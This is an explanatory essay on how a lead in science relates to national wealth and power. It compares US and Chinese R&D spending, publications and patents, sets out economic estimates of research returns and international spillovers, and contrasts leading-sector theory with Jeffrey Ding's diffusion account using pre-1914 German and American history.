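# Scientific leadership and national power, and whether AI changes the link between them

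## The claim, and how a country's lead in science is measured

A country has scientific leadership, or a science-and-technology lead, when it outdoes other countries in producing new knowledge and techniques. Governments have treated such a lead as a source of wealth and military strength since at least the Second World War, when state research programmes produced airborne radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. They pursue it by paying for research and development (R&D), the organised work of finding new knowledge and turning it into products, processes or weapons. The science-policy scholar Caroline Wagner (2026) writes in *China surpasses US in research spending* that the United States ran the world's most productive research enterprise for 80 years. China has now passed it on several measures. Both countries are also building AI systems that do part of a researcher's job,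 which gives their governments a new reason to ask what a scientific lead is worth.

The claim that science makes a state powerful depends on several steps. Research yields knowledge, which firms use to raise productivity (output per unit of input) and armed forces use to build better weapons. Higher productivity makes the country richer, and wealth and weapons give it power over others. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. A laboratory may discover something that no domestic firm adopts, a rival may read the paper and bring the product to market first, or a rich country may choose not to arm.

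### Who made the claim

The classic American version of the claim comes from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed US wartime research. President Roosevelt asked him in 1944 how the country should organise science in peacetime, and Bush delivered his answer, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, to President Truman in July 1945. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that a nation that depended on others for new basic knowledge "will be slow in its industrial progress" and weak in world trade. He also made a military case for science, and wanted civilian scientists to keep working on weapons problems after the war.

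Bush's report also conceded, awkwardly for his thesis, that American mechanics in the nineteenth century had built largely on the discoveries of European scientists, and that the United States had industrialised very well that way. He replied that the country could no longer count on a ravaged Europe for fundamental knowledge. That reply depends on the state of Europe in 1945, and does not show that a country must make its own discoveries when a healthy foreign supply exists. Whether it must is still the main question in dispute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has turned against Bush's model. Its *Testimony Regarding Science Standards and Strategic Competition* urges Congress to stop treating investigator-led basic research as the dominant paradigm, given the industrial competition with China.

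The historian Paul Kennedy supplied the later links in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that economies grow at uneven rates, partly because technological and organisational breakthroughs favour one society over another, and that military balances eventually follow. A state's military and territorial influence lags behind its economic rise, he wrote, because a fast-growing country often prefers getting rich to buying arms. His examples were Britain in the 1860s, the United States in the 1890s and the Japan of his own day. The United States did go on to arm. Japan's growth stalled a few years after the book came out, and its military influence never matched its former economic weight, so the pattern is a tendency, not a rule. Kennedy acknowledged that geography, alliances and morale also matter.

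Officials in both countries still make the claim in much the same terms. The National Bureau of Statistics of China writes in its *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) that the scale and intensity of R&D reflect a country's scientific strength and "core competitiveness", but it does not include military power in the claim. The US National Science Board, which by law reports to the president and Congress on the state of American science every two years, does include it. The board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) says that the outputs of research and the people behind them "contribute to the economic competitiveness and national security of the United States".

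### Power, discovery and use

"Power" has two common meanings, which are easily confused in arguments about scientific leadership. Some writers mean resources, such as income, factories, soldiers and laboratories. Others follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 defined power as the ability to get another actor to do what it would not otherwise do. Resources are easier to count, but they often fail to produce this kind of influence. The United States had far greater wealth and better technology than North Vietnam and still did not get its way. Evidence that research raises a country's income therefore shows that it adds to the country's resources, but a further argument is needed to show that it adds to the country's influence.

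"Leadership" also has two meanings here. A country can lead in discovery, by finding things first, or in use, by having more of its firms and armed forces work with the results. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, within one economy or from one country to another. It matters most for a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving and finds uses in most industries, as electricity and computing have. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of how great powers rise on diffusion. Productivity gains come from use, and economists track them with total factor productivity, which is an economy's output divided by its combined inputs, such as labour and capital. If output grows by 10 percent while inputs grow by 4 percent, total factor productivity rises by a little under 6 percent.

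Even in the country that leads in a technology, use can lag far behind invention and vary widely between industries and firms. In 2020–22, the latest years for which the National Science Board had data, 26 percent of the US software industry used AI in its production processes, compared with 4 percent of the economy as a whole. The share was 37 percent among firms with more than 10,000 employees and 4 percent among the smallest firms. These figures predate the current wave of AI products and are surely higher now.

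### Who spends the most: one total, two answers

Two official statements from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In March the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the standard international statistics on research, reported that China had caught up with the United States in R&D spending in 2024 and even passed it, with both countries spending more than 1 trillion dollars. In October China's statistics bureau put the country's R&D spending for 2025 at 3.93 trillion yuan. *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (Global Times, 2026) converts this to about 584.5 billion dollars and ranks China second in the world. The Chinese figure is therefore little more than half the OECD's, even though it covers a later year, after spending had grown another 8.2 percent.

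The two statements differ by about half a trillion dollars because they convert yuan to dollars at different rates. The National Bureau of Statistics of China put the country's R&D spending in 2024 at 3,632.68 billion yuan. To compare that with American spending, the OECD prefers purchasing-power parity (PPP), the number of yuan that buys in China what one dollar buys in the United States. Its latest estimate is about 3.5. The National Science Board, using OECD data, gives China's total as $1.028 trillion, which implies a rate of 3.53 yuan to the dollar. The comparable US figure is $1.009 trillion, so by this measure China spent 102 percent as much as the United States.

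At 4 yuan to the dollar, the purchasing power parity for 2020, the same Chinese total comes to 908 billion dollars, or 90 percent of the US figure (the OECD gives a range of 90 to 95). At market exchange rates, the OECD puts China's spending at about half the US total of 1.009 trillion dollars. That is some 505 billion dollars, which implies a rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The OECD also mentions a market rate of 6, but that doesn't fit its own comparison, because it would put China's R&D spending at 60 percent of the US total.

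Dividing China's 3,632.68 billion yuan of R&D spending by the United States' 1.009 trillion dollars gives 3.60, so China is ahead only if research that costs a dollar in the United States costs less than 3.60 yuan in China. The OECD's estimate is 3.53 yuan, about 2 percent below that threshold. The OECD warns that statisticians design these parities for whole economies and may revise them significantly. The estimate therefore reflects the prices of things like restaurant meals and haircuts, which are cheap in China, while research budgets also have to cover electron microscopes and imported chips, which are not. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of Chinese R&D money bought goods at market exchange rates and the rest went as far as the OECD assumes, China's total would drop to about 923 billion dollars, and the United States would be ahead by roughly a tenth of that.

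Market exchange rates are also a problem, because they move for reasons unrelated to research. On 2 March 2026 CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, converted the 2025 total of 3.93 trillion yuan to 551 billion dollars. Three days later *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, converted nearly the same yuan total to 569 billion dollars. By October the figure was 584.5 billion. The dollar figure had risen by more than 30 billion in seven months, while the yuan total had hardly changed.

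The PPP figure is the better starting point for comparing national research effort, because most of the money spent on research in China pays Chinese salaries and Chinese builders. The market-rate figure is more useful for judging what a research budget can buy abroad, such as an imported machine tool, a foreign licence, or the work of a scientist who expects a Californian salary. But the margin in the PPP comparison is 2 percent, and the price index behind it was made for another purpose, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the countries are about level.

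The long-term trend is more robust. According to the National Science Board, China's share of world R&D spending rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 30 percent in 2024, while the US share fell from 39 to 29 percent. The US share had been 69 percent in 1960 (Ostertag, 2026, *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment*). But the trend still depends partly on how currencies are converted. At market exchange rates, Chinese R&D spending rose from 8 percent of the US level in 2004 to 44 percent in 2014, and then only to 50 percent by 2024.

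### What the money buys

R&D totals combine very different activities. Basic research aims to produce new knowledge with no particular application in view, applied research aims to produce knowledge for a specific purpose, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The table compares the two countries in 2024, using figures from the National Science Board and the National Bureau of Statistics of China, with yuan converted at the implied parity of 3.53.

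| Type of R&D, 2024 | United States ($bn) | China (bn yuan) | China ($bn at PPP) | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 145 | 250 | 71 | 49% |
| Applied research | 180 | 431 | 122 | 68% |
| Experimental development | 668 | 2,952 | 835 | 125% |
| Total | 993 | 3,633 | 1,028 | 103% |

(The US total here follows American domestic definitions and so comes out slightly below the 1.009 trillion used for international comparison.)

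On these numbers, China's overtaking of the United States comes entirely from development spending. The United States spends about twice as much on basic research, so it still has a large lead if Bush was right that basic research sets the pace. China is ahead by a quarter if most of the national gain comes from turning known science into products. China is also closing the gap in basic research. *3,93 Billionen Yuan für Forschung*, in the Berliner Zeitung, reports that China's spending on it grew by 13.3 percent in 2025 and reached 7.21 percent of the country's R&D. The US share is about 15 percent. The exact ratios are uncertain, because deciding whether a project is "basic" or "applied" takes judgement, and the two national surveys may draw the line in different places.

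Total R&D spending can also rise while funding for basic and applied research falls. The US administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise defence R&D by nearly 80 percent, but Ostertag points out that much of the increase is for development and late-stage testing. The same request would cut the Defense Department's basic research by 9 percent and its applied research by 15 percent.

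Spending is a measure of input, so a wasteful laboratory adds as much to the total as a brilliant one with the same budget. Analysts use papers and patents to measure results.

### Papers

China published 31 percent of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024 and the United States 12 percent, by the National Science Board's count. The number of articles is a poor guide to their quality, partly because some university systems reward quantity and partly because paper mills fabricate articles and sell authorship. The Board therefore also looks at articles in the top 1 percent of their field by citations. For 2022, 1.7 percent of papers with US authors were in that group, compared with 1.3 percent of papers with Chinese authors.

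American commentators often cite this rate as proof that the United States still leads in quality, but a country's stock of important results depends on the number of highly cited papers it produces. US authors contributed to nearly 240,000 internationally co-authored articles in 2024, which made up 41 percent of their output, so they contributed to roughly 585,000 articles in all. At a rate of 1.7 percent, about 10,000 of those would be highly cited. China produced 31 percent of the world total, or more than 1 million articles, and at a rate of 1.3 percent about 14,000 would be highly cited. This calculation mixes 2022 rates with 2024 volumes, and it understates China's output by giving Chinese authors only partial credit for joint papers. Still, it is fairly clear that China produces more highly cited papers, even though an American paper is more likely to be one.

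Counts of papers in leading journals also show China ahead of the United States. According to a working paper by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, cited in ITIF (2026), Chinese authors wrote over 35 percent of the papers in top-tier journals in 2022, up from almost none in 1980, while the US share fell from 60 percent to about 25. The Nature Index, which credits countries for their contributions to 145 selected journals in the natural and health sciences, has ranked China first since 2023. In its 2025 edition, China's adjusted share rose by 17.4 percent in a year and the US share fell by 10.1 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *China overtakes US to become world's R&D research leader*. The index leaves out most engineering and computer science, and publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that a paper is good.

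Cassidy Sugimoto, who studies science indicators at the Georgia Institute of Technology, warned against switching to whichever measure still favours one's own side, as reported in Science|Business' *Don't move the goalposts* (2025). She also said that, by R&D investment alone, the United States would lose scientific leadership to China that year. Her warning is a good reason to state rate and count together.

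Even the best paper count leaves out unpublished work, including weapons research and much of what companies do. It also assigns a paper to the country of the author's institution. Of the science and engineering workers with doctorates in the United States in 2023, 46 percent had been born abroad. Their papers rightly count as American, but part of the American lead comes from people who could have worked elsewhere and may still leave. Citations also take years to build up, so the most careful measures describe the research of three or four years ago.

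The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, runs a widely quoted tracker that places China first in 66 of 74 technologies. The tracker ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of research papers in each field, so it is a more detailed paper count with the same limitations as other paper counts. It is evidence about discovery, but it doesn't measure whose jet engines last longest or whose army has the better drones.

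### Patents and production

Patents are more closely tied to practical use, because inventors who pay for them expect them to be worth something. Chinese inventors received about 83,000 AI patents in 2024, three-quarters of the world total, according to the National Science Board, which counts patents granted in any jurisdiction. They also received the most patents in biotechnology, semiconductors, quantum technology and nuclear technology. But 1.73 percent of American AI patents granted in 2021 were among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with 1.36 percent of Chinese ones. The gap was much larger in biotechnology, where the American share was 3.07 percent and the Chinese share 1.18 percent.

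Many inventions are patented only in their home country. China's patent office granted 972,000 invention patents in 2025, but the country recorded only 78,000 applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, the usual route for seeking protection in several countries, according to AFPBB News' *2025年の中国の研究開発費支出は8.1%増の約90兆円相当* (2026). Patent counts also miss much of the work in fields where firms prefer secrecy, and they don't show whether anyone has built the inventions.

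For that one has to look at output. China is the largest manufacturer in industries that depend heavily on knowledge and technology, with 2.4 trillion dollars of value added in 2024 on the National Science Board's figures. The United States is far ahead in services of the same kind, with 43 percent of the world total against China's 11, and it still has the largest share in aircraft and spacecraft, pharmaceuticals, medical instruments and weapons. Put manufacturing and services together and the two are close, at 28 percent for the United States and 25 for China. China had the largest share of semiconductor production as well, at 30 percent, though value added does not separate the most advanced chips from cheap ones. (For AI, shares of computing power are a further measure, with a ranking of their own.)

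These output figures don't show where the underlying ideas came from, which was often abroad. US patents issued in 2024 cited scientific articles about 642,000 times, and 56 percent of those citations were to work by foreign authors.

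## How research raises national income, and how much of the gain stays at home

American inventors can draw so heavily on foreign science because one person's use of an idea does not use it up. Economists therefore call ideas nonrival. Any number of factories can follow a vaccine's recipe at once, while each dose protects only one patient. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of calculus, which mathematicians invented once, in the seventeenth century, and people have used ever since.

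Adding more machines can't keep raising income per head, because a machinist gains less from a second lathe than from the first, and almost nothing from a third. A better way of cutting metal improves every lathe in the country, and discovering it costs the same whether ten workshops use it or ten thousand. In the standard model of growth, which Robert Solow published in 1956, income per person stops rising in the long run unless technology improves.

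### The idea production function

How fast technology improves depends on how much research people do and on how hard the remaining problems are. Growth economists combine the two in an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) as a proxy for it. R is research effort, which comes from trained people and is beginning to come from AI systems too.

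The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, because many of the new researchers repeat what others are doing. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is above zero, growth with the same number of researchers slows as technology advances.

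When β is positive, growth stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. The long-run growth rate of technology therefore equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort that grows by 3 percent a year supports technological growth of 1 percent a year.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity, meaning the growth obtained per researcher, fell sharply in a range of industries, products and firms while research effort rose. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

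By the mid-2010s, when the comparison ends, chip density had doubled about 21 times and the research workforce had doubled a little over four times. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2 for chips. Estimates for the whole US economy are far higher, at around 3. At that value, once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the old rate takes eight times as much research.

Bloom and colleagues found the same decline in research productivity at the level of whole firms, which can move into new products when an old line stops yielding gains, so the finding does not rest on chips alone. Official statistics may also miss part of the growth. Jones and Summers cite a government commission's estimate that US consumer price inflation was overstated by 1.1 percentage points a year in the 1990s, which would mean that real growth was higher than reported. But correcting a bias of constant size would raise growth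 equally in every year, so the bias could explain the decline only if it had become much worse over time. The chip result does not depend on a price index, because it is based on transistor counts.

### What research returns

Research can still be a very good investment when ideas are getting harder to find, provided that the gains are large compared with the cost. The gains are difficult to measure because governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, or when a promising technology has already appeared. Growth would then follow the spending without being caused by it.

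The most careful attempt to get around this for the United States is *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025). They collected Congress's R&D appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used appropriations because firms can anticipate the money years before it reaches laboratories. They then read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each of 257 large changes in appropriations had happened. They set aside 46 of these as reactions to the state of the economy, such as the 2009 stimulus package, and tracked productivity for up to 15 years after the others.

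Productivity does not change for several years after an increase in nondefence R&D appropriations. It then starts to rise, and after 15 years it is about 0.2 percent higher for every 1 percent added to the stock of government R&D capital (past research spending, less depreciation). The intermediate effects appear in a plausible order. Valuable patents rise before productivity does, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates is more than 1 percent higher after about ten years.

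Part of that gain came from the additional schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments built in the years after these increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of this building and fitted the whole 15-year path, which left a direct effect of about 0.11 percent. The stock of government R&D capital is worth only about 6 percent of GDP, so adding 1 percent to it costs 0.06 percent of GDP once. The addition yields about 0.11 percent of GDP every year for as long as the government maintains the larger stock, a gross annual return of over 180 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens's more reliable specifications give gross returns of 140 to 210 percent, before subtracting 16 points for depreciation.

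This work is also the source of the often-repeated claim that government R&D explains about a fifth of US productivity growth since the Second World War. The claim is accurate if it refers to *nondefence* R&D and business-sector productivity. Under the paper's central assumptions, such research contributed 0.48 of the 1.98 percentage points of annual total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 1947–69, and 0.19 of the 0.87 points in 2010–21. Older figures still circulate. ITIF's *Govt RD Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023) took its fraction from the first draft of *The Returns to Government R&D*, and an earlier abstract of that paper gave returns of 150 to 300 percent.

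Much of the precision of the new figures comes from the space race, when budgets changed more sharply than they have since. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, their central estimate hardly changes, but the range around it widens considerably. When they leave out the years around 1960, the estimate is only marginally statistically significant. The growth accounting also assumes that a given percentage increase in research capital had the same effect in 1950 as in 2020, which is a strong assumption if ideas really are getting harder to find.

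Jones and Summers used a much simpler method to estimate the returns on all R&D, public and private. They asked what would happen if a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed where it had left off. It would save a year's research budget, about 2.7 percent of GDP in the United States. But its income would then run a year behind, so it would be poorer by one year's growth, about 1.8 percent, every year from then on. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, that permanent loss is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of one year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research, or an annual return of 67 percent.

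The calculation attributes all growth in income per head to research, and Jones and Summers spend most of their chapter testing how much that matters. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the $13.30 drops to $4.90. If new ideas are useless until firms build them into new equipment, and the cost of that equipment is counted too, the figure is between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise it, because GDP leaves out most of the value of longer lives and understates improvements in products. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure. Even if half of all productivity growth came at no cost from workers tinkering on the job, the return on research would still be well above the return on most investments.

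Neither method is sufficient by itself. The Jones and Summers approach lumps government and private research together, while studies of single programmes may pick untypical ones, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. But the two sets of results are consistent. Fieldhouse and Mertens combined the 67 percent return for all R&D with one of their own central estimates, 171 percent for nondefence government R&D, and assumed that defence R&D returned nothing. These figures imply a 56 percent return on private R&D. An earlier study of US firms, which used changes in research tax credits, had found 55 percent. The methods are too rough for us to read much into so close a match, but the finding that research has a high return seems about as well established as anything in this part of economics.

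### Defence research

The zero for defence R&D in that calculation was an assumption. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates of the effect of defence appropriations on productivity ranged from negative to positive depending on the specification, all with wide margins of error. Productivity rose somewhat between two and eight years after an increase in appropriations, but the rise then disappeared.

They suggest two explanations. Much military research is secret, so civilian firms can't build on it. Defence research money is also spent differently. At the peak, up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research. They also say defence research may take longer than 15 years to pay off. Their data begin after the wartime programmes that produced radar and penicillin.

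Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, reached a more favourable result by comparing industries across OECD countries and firms within France. Governments may subsidise an industry because it is thriving or because it is failing, which makes the effect of the funding hard to measure. Defence budgets depend more on wars and strategy than on an industry's prospects, so the authors used predicted changes in defence R&D to isolate government funding unrelated to those prospects. They found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded R&D led firms in the industry to raise their own R&D by roughly 5 percent, and that productivity also rose.

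These findings are compatible if defence money moves research around within a country. A missile programme can lead electronics firms to hire more engineers, and an industry-level study will record the increase, but some of those engineers would otherwise have worked on something else. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that private R&D capital rises by up to 85 cents per extra dollar of defence R&D capital after about five years, and later falls below where it would have been by a similar amount. It remains unclear whether defence research makes the whole economy richer, and a government that justifies it as growth policy is relying on the weakest part of this evidence.

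### How the gain leaks abroad

All these are returns to society, by which economists usually mean the nation. Fieldhouse and Mertens measure only American productivity. Jones and Summers, in their baseline, credit all American growth to American research. But growth would continue even if American laboratories closed, because researchers in Germany and Japan would go on working and American firms would go on using their results.

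To account for this, Jones and Summers repeat the calculation for the G7 and for the OECD as a whole, so that most ideas that cross a border stay within the group. The returns are higher, at 88 and 159 percent respectively. But the growth rates behind them (2.2 and 3.5 percent a year per head since 2000) look too high to be net of inflation, so these estimates deserve little weight. Still, counting a larger group of countries does capture more of the benefit.

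Ideas cross borders through papers and patents, through people who change jobs, and through traded goods. In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman studied the role of trade by comparing the productivity of 22 countries over two decades with each country's own R&D and the R&D of the countries it imported from. They concluded that about a quarter of the benefit from R&D in a G7 country went to its trading partners. Wolfgang Keller later repeated the exercise with trade partners assigned at random and got results at least as good, which suggests that foreign research matters but may not arrive through imports.

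*International Technology Diffusion* (1999), by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, uses foreign patents to trace roughly where ideas spread. An inventor who pays for a patent in another country presumably expects somebody there to use the invention. In their model, fitted to the five leading research economies of the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain), research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home. The United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five.

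Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the two-thirds figure held for the whole world today, and that a country's growth depended on its own research plus two-thirds of everyone else's. The United States does about 29 percent of the world's R&D, so its own work would count for 29 and foreign work for two-thirds of 71, or about 47. American research would then account for 38 percent of American growth. For a country that does 3 percent of the world's R&D, domestic research would account for about 4 percent of growth. Ideas surely travel less easily between the United States and China now than they did between France and Germany in the 1980s, so the true home share for both is probably higher. But even a country with a very large research system seems to get much of its growth from research done abroad. By this calculation, Coe and Helpman's estimate of a quarter probably understates the share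 of the gain that goes abroad, since it covers only what travels with imports.

Some of the gain stays where the research is done, because skills and suppliers move less easily than papers. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite work by Kantor and Whalley, who found that NASA's spending during the moon programme produced a lasting increase in manufacturing output in the places that received it. They also cite Gross and Sampat on American technology clusters that grew out of research contracts in the Second World War.

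### Edgerton's objection

The historian David Edgerton raises a more basic doubt, most accessibly in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). If national research drove national growth, the countries that spent most on R&D should have grown fastest, and in the twentieth century they did not. Britain spent far more on R&D than Italy for decades after the war, yet Italy caught up with it in income per head in the 1980s. Spain spent less than 1 percent of its GDP on R&D through the 1980s and 1990s while growing faster than most of Western Europe. Edgerton argues that most of the technology any country uses comes from elsewhere, and he calls the assumption that a nation depends on its own inventions techno-nationalism.

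The usual reply is that spillovers and catch-up would produce this pattern even if research caused all growth. A country well behind the frontier can grow fast with little R&D by adopting what others have already invented. A country at the frontier has nothing left to copy, so it must do a lot of research just to grow slowly. In a sample that includes both kinds of country, the correlation between R&D and growth can easily be negative. In Eaton and Kortum's model, every country eventually grows at the same rate, whatever it spends on research, and countries differ only in how rich they are. A regression of growth on national R&D would find no effect there, even though all growth in the model comes from research.

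This means that the weak correlation is no evidence against research as the source of *the world's* growth. But governments make claims about their own country, and if Italy could catch up with Britain by using other countries' research, then British research gave Britain no lasting advantage over Italy. Edgerton would presumably accept this reply and say that it supports his objection to the national claim.

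Studying one country over time gives a better answer than comparing countries. Fieldhouse and Mertens compare the United States before and after changes in its research budget and find that American productivity responds. So national research can raise national income, at least in a large economy near the frontier. Their result doesn't show whether American research raises American income more than other countries' incomes, which depends on how quickly those countries catch up.

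### What a lag is worth

The simplest way to put a number on this comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They distinguished the best technology known from the technology in use, which trails it by some number of years, and argued that a more educated workforce shortens the delay. The same reasoning applies to two countries. Suppose the leader's technology starts at a level A₀ and grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it stands at

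leader = A₀ × e^(gt)

where e is about 2.718, the base of continuous growth. The follower uses what the leader was using T years earlier:

follower = A₀ × e^(g(t − T))

Divide the first by the second and both A₀ and t drop out:

leader / follower = e^(gT)

If the frontier grows at 2 percent a year and the follower trails by 10 years, gT is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.22, so the leader is about 22 percent ahead. The lead stays the same as long as the growth rate and the lag do. The follower's technology also grows at 2 percent a year, even if the follower does no research of its own.

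The leader's advantage therefore depends on the growth rate and the lag together, as the table shows.

| Frontier growth per year | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% ahead | 11% ahead | 22% ahead |
| 2% | 11% ahead | 22% ahead | 49% ahead |
| 4% | 22% ahead | 49% ahead | 123% ahead |

A five-year lead in a technology that improves by 4 percent a year is worth as much as a 20-year lead in one that improves by 1 percent. If a technology stops improving, a lead in it is worth nothing once the follower has had time to copy it. Because AI is improving so fast, a lag of months might matter a lot.

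The lag can shorten when the frontier speeds up. In a second version of their model, Nelson and Phelps let the follower improve faster the further behind it is. If the follower's growth rate equals a catch-up speed c times the percentage gap, the gap settles at g/c, where g is the frontier's growth rate and both countries grow equally fast. A catch-up speed of 0.09 gives the same 22 percent gap when the frontier grows at 2 percent. If frontier growth doubles to 4 percent, the gap widens to 44 percent, a little less than the 49 percent in the table, because the follower's lag has shortened from about 10 years to about 9. The leader still gains from faster growth, and a follower can still shrink the gap by raising c, for instance by training more engineers.

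The formula works best for countries whose incomes are already fairly close. Some countries have incomes 20 times higher than others. At 2 percent growth, a lag would have to be 150 years long to explain a gap that large, but people in the poorest countries have mobile phones and vaccines. Their countries do have far fewer firms that use modern methods, and often worse roads and courts.

The formula also shows how the gains from extra research divide between two countries with nearly equal technology. Suppose the leader spends enough on research to raise frontier growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, and the follower continues to trail by 10 years. After 50 years, the leader's technology is 28 percent better than it would have been without the extra research. The follower, which paid for none of that research, has had 40 years of the faster growth, so its technology is 22 percent better. The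 leader's margin over the follower has grown from 22 to 28 percent. The programme is a great success for a government that wants its citizens to be richer, but it does much less for one that wants to pull away from its rival, because the rival gains almost as much. That government would have widened its margin more by finding a way to lengthen the lag.

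## Why the inventing country was often not the one that gained most

The lag formula measures technology in use, so a country can shorten its own lag as well as try to lengthen its rival's. The country that discovers something isn't always the first to use it widely. British engineers built many of the first precision machine tools in the early nineteenth century, but American factories used them far more widely. Germany had the world's best industrial chemists before 1914, but its income per head was still a quarter below Britain's.

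Political scientists disagree about how to explain such cases. Leading-sector theorists think a state rises by dominating the newest industries. Jeffrey Ding thinks it rises by adopting new technology across its whole economy, wherever the technology came from. Which account a government believes will affect whether it focuses on guarding its best laboratories or on training many ordinary engineers.

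### Monopoly profits or wide use

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry built around a technical breakthrough. The theory starts from the product cycle, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1966. Firms in a rich country tend to introduce a new product first because they have customers nearby who can afford it. For some years they are the only exporters and can charge high prices. Once the design stops changing much, foreign firms learn to make the product more cheaply, and the country that invented it may later import it.

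The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin applied this to the power of states in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that while the monopoly lasts, a country can put the profits into more industry, more research and a stronger military. As the technology spreads abroad, the country declines unless it keeps creating new industries. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), George Modelski and William Thompson traced waves of growth in new industries, each about half a century long, and linked the dominant power of each era to a lead in them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, attributes past hegemony to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A 2024 IMF review of Ding's book credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing this view.

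Ding (2021) proposed the alternative in his Oxford doctoral thesis, which became the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He starts from general-purpose technologies, which he told The Wire China reach their full effect only after other technologies have changed to fit them. In an early factory, one steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing it with one large electric motor saved little. Factories gained much more when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about half in 1919.

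Wide use of a technology can add more to national productivity growth than a fast-improving new industry. An industry's contribution is roughly its share of the economy times its own productivity growth. A new industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy, with productivity growing by 8 percent a year, would add 0.16 percentage points. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 1 percent a year, but in industries that make up 40 percent of the economy, would add 0.4 points. Leading-sector theorists therefore have to argue that export profits, and what the country does with them, make up the difference.

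The table sets out where the two accounts differ.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When a country gains most | Early, before rivals copy the product | Late, often decades after the technology appears |
| What it must do better than its rivals | Innovate, and keep the innovation to itself | Spread the technology through its own economy |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | In many industries, old and new |
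| Institutions that help | Elite research centres and firms | Broad engineering training, close ties between universities and firms |

### Dyes and machine tools, 1870–1914

Germany and the United States both challenged Britain in the decades before the First World War. Germany was far stronger than the United States in chemicals, the standard example of a leading sector in that period. According to Ding's book, Germany made over 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, while the United States had only seven dye firms in 1914. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per head as follows, in 1990 dollars at purchasing-power parity:

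| | 1870 | 1913 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.0% |
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 1.8% |
| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 1.6% |

Germany's lead in dyes did little for the rest of its economy, partly because the knowledge was so specific. A chemist at Bayer or BASF who found a new molecule gave his firm a product to sell worldwide, but a better blue dye doesn't help a paper mill. Chemical engineering is much more general because it deals with operations that most chemical plants share, such as distilling, filtering, drying and heating. The American consultant Arthur D. Little named these "unit operations" in 1915. An engineer who had learned distillation at an oil refinery could also work on alcohol or coal tar, and a university could teach all the unit operations to students who would then work in dozens of industries.

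For the economy as a whole, chemical engineering mattered more than chemistry, and the Americans were better at it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered a course in chemical engineering from 1888. German companies instead usually paired a research chemist with a mechanical engineer, which suited a large dye firm very well but left less for anyone outside the firm to learn.

Chemical engineering can't explain why the United States had already passed Britain by 1913, though, because most of its effect came between the wars. Electricity can't explain it either, because American factories were still converting to electric motors then and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. But electricity does provide good evidence that a country can lead in using a technology without dominating its production. In 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per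 head as Germany, although German companies such as Siemens and AEG were among the best makers of electrical equipment.

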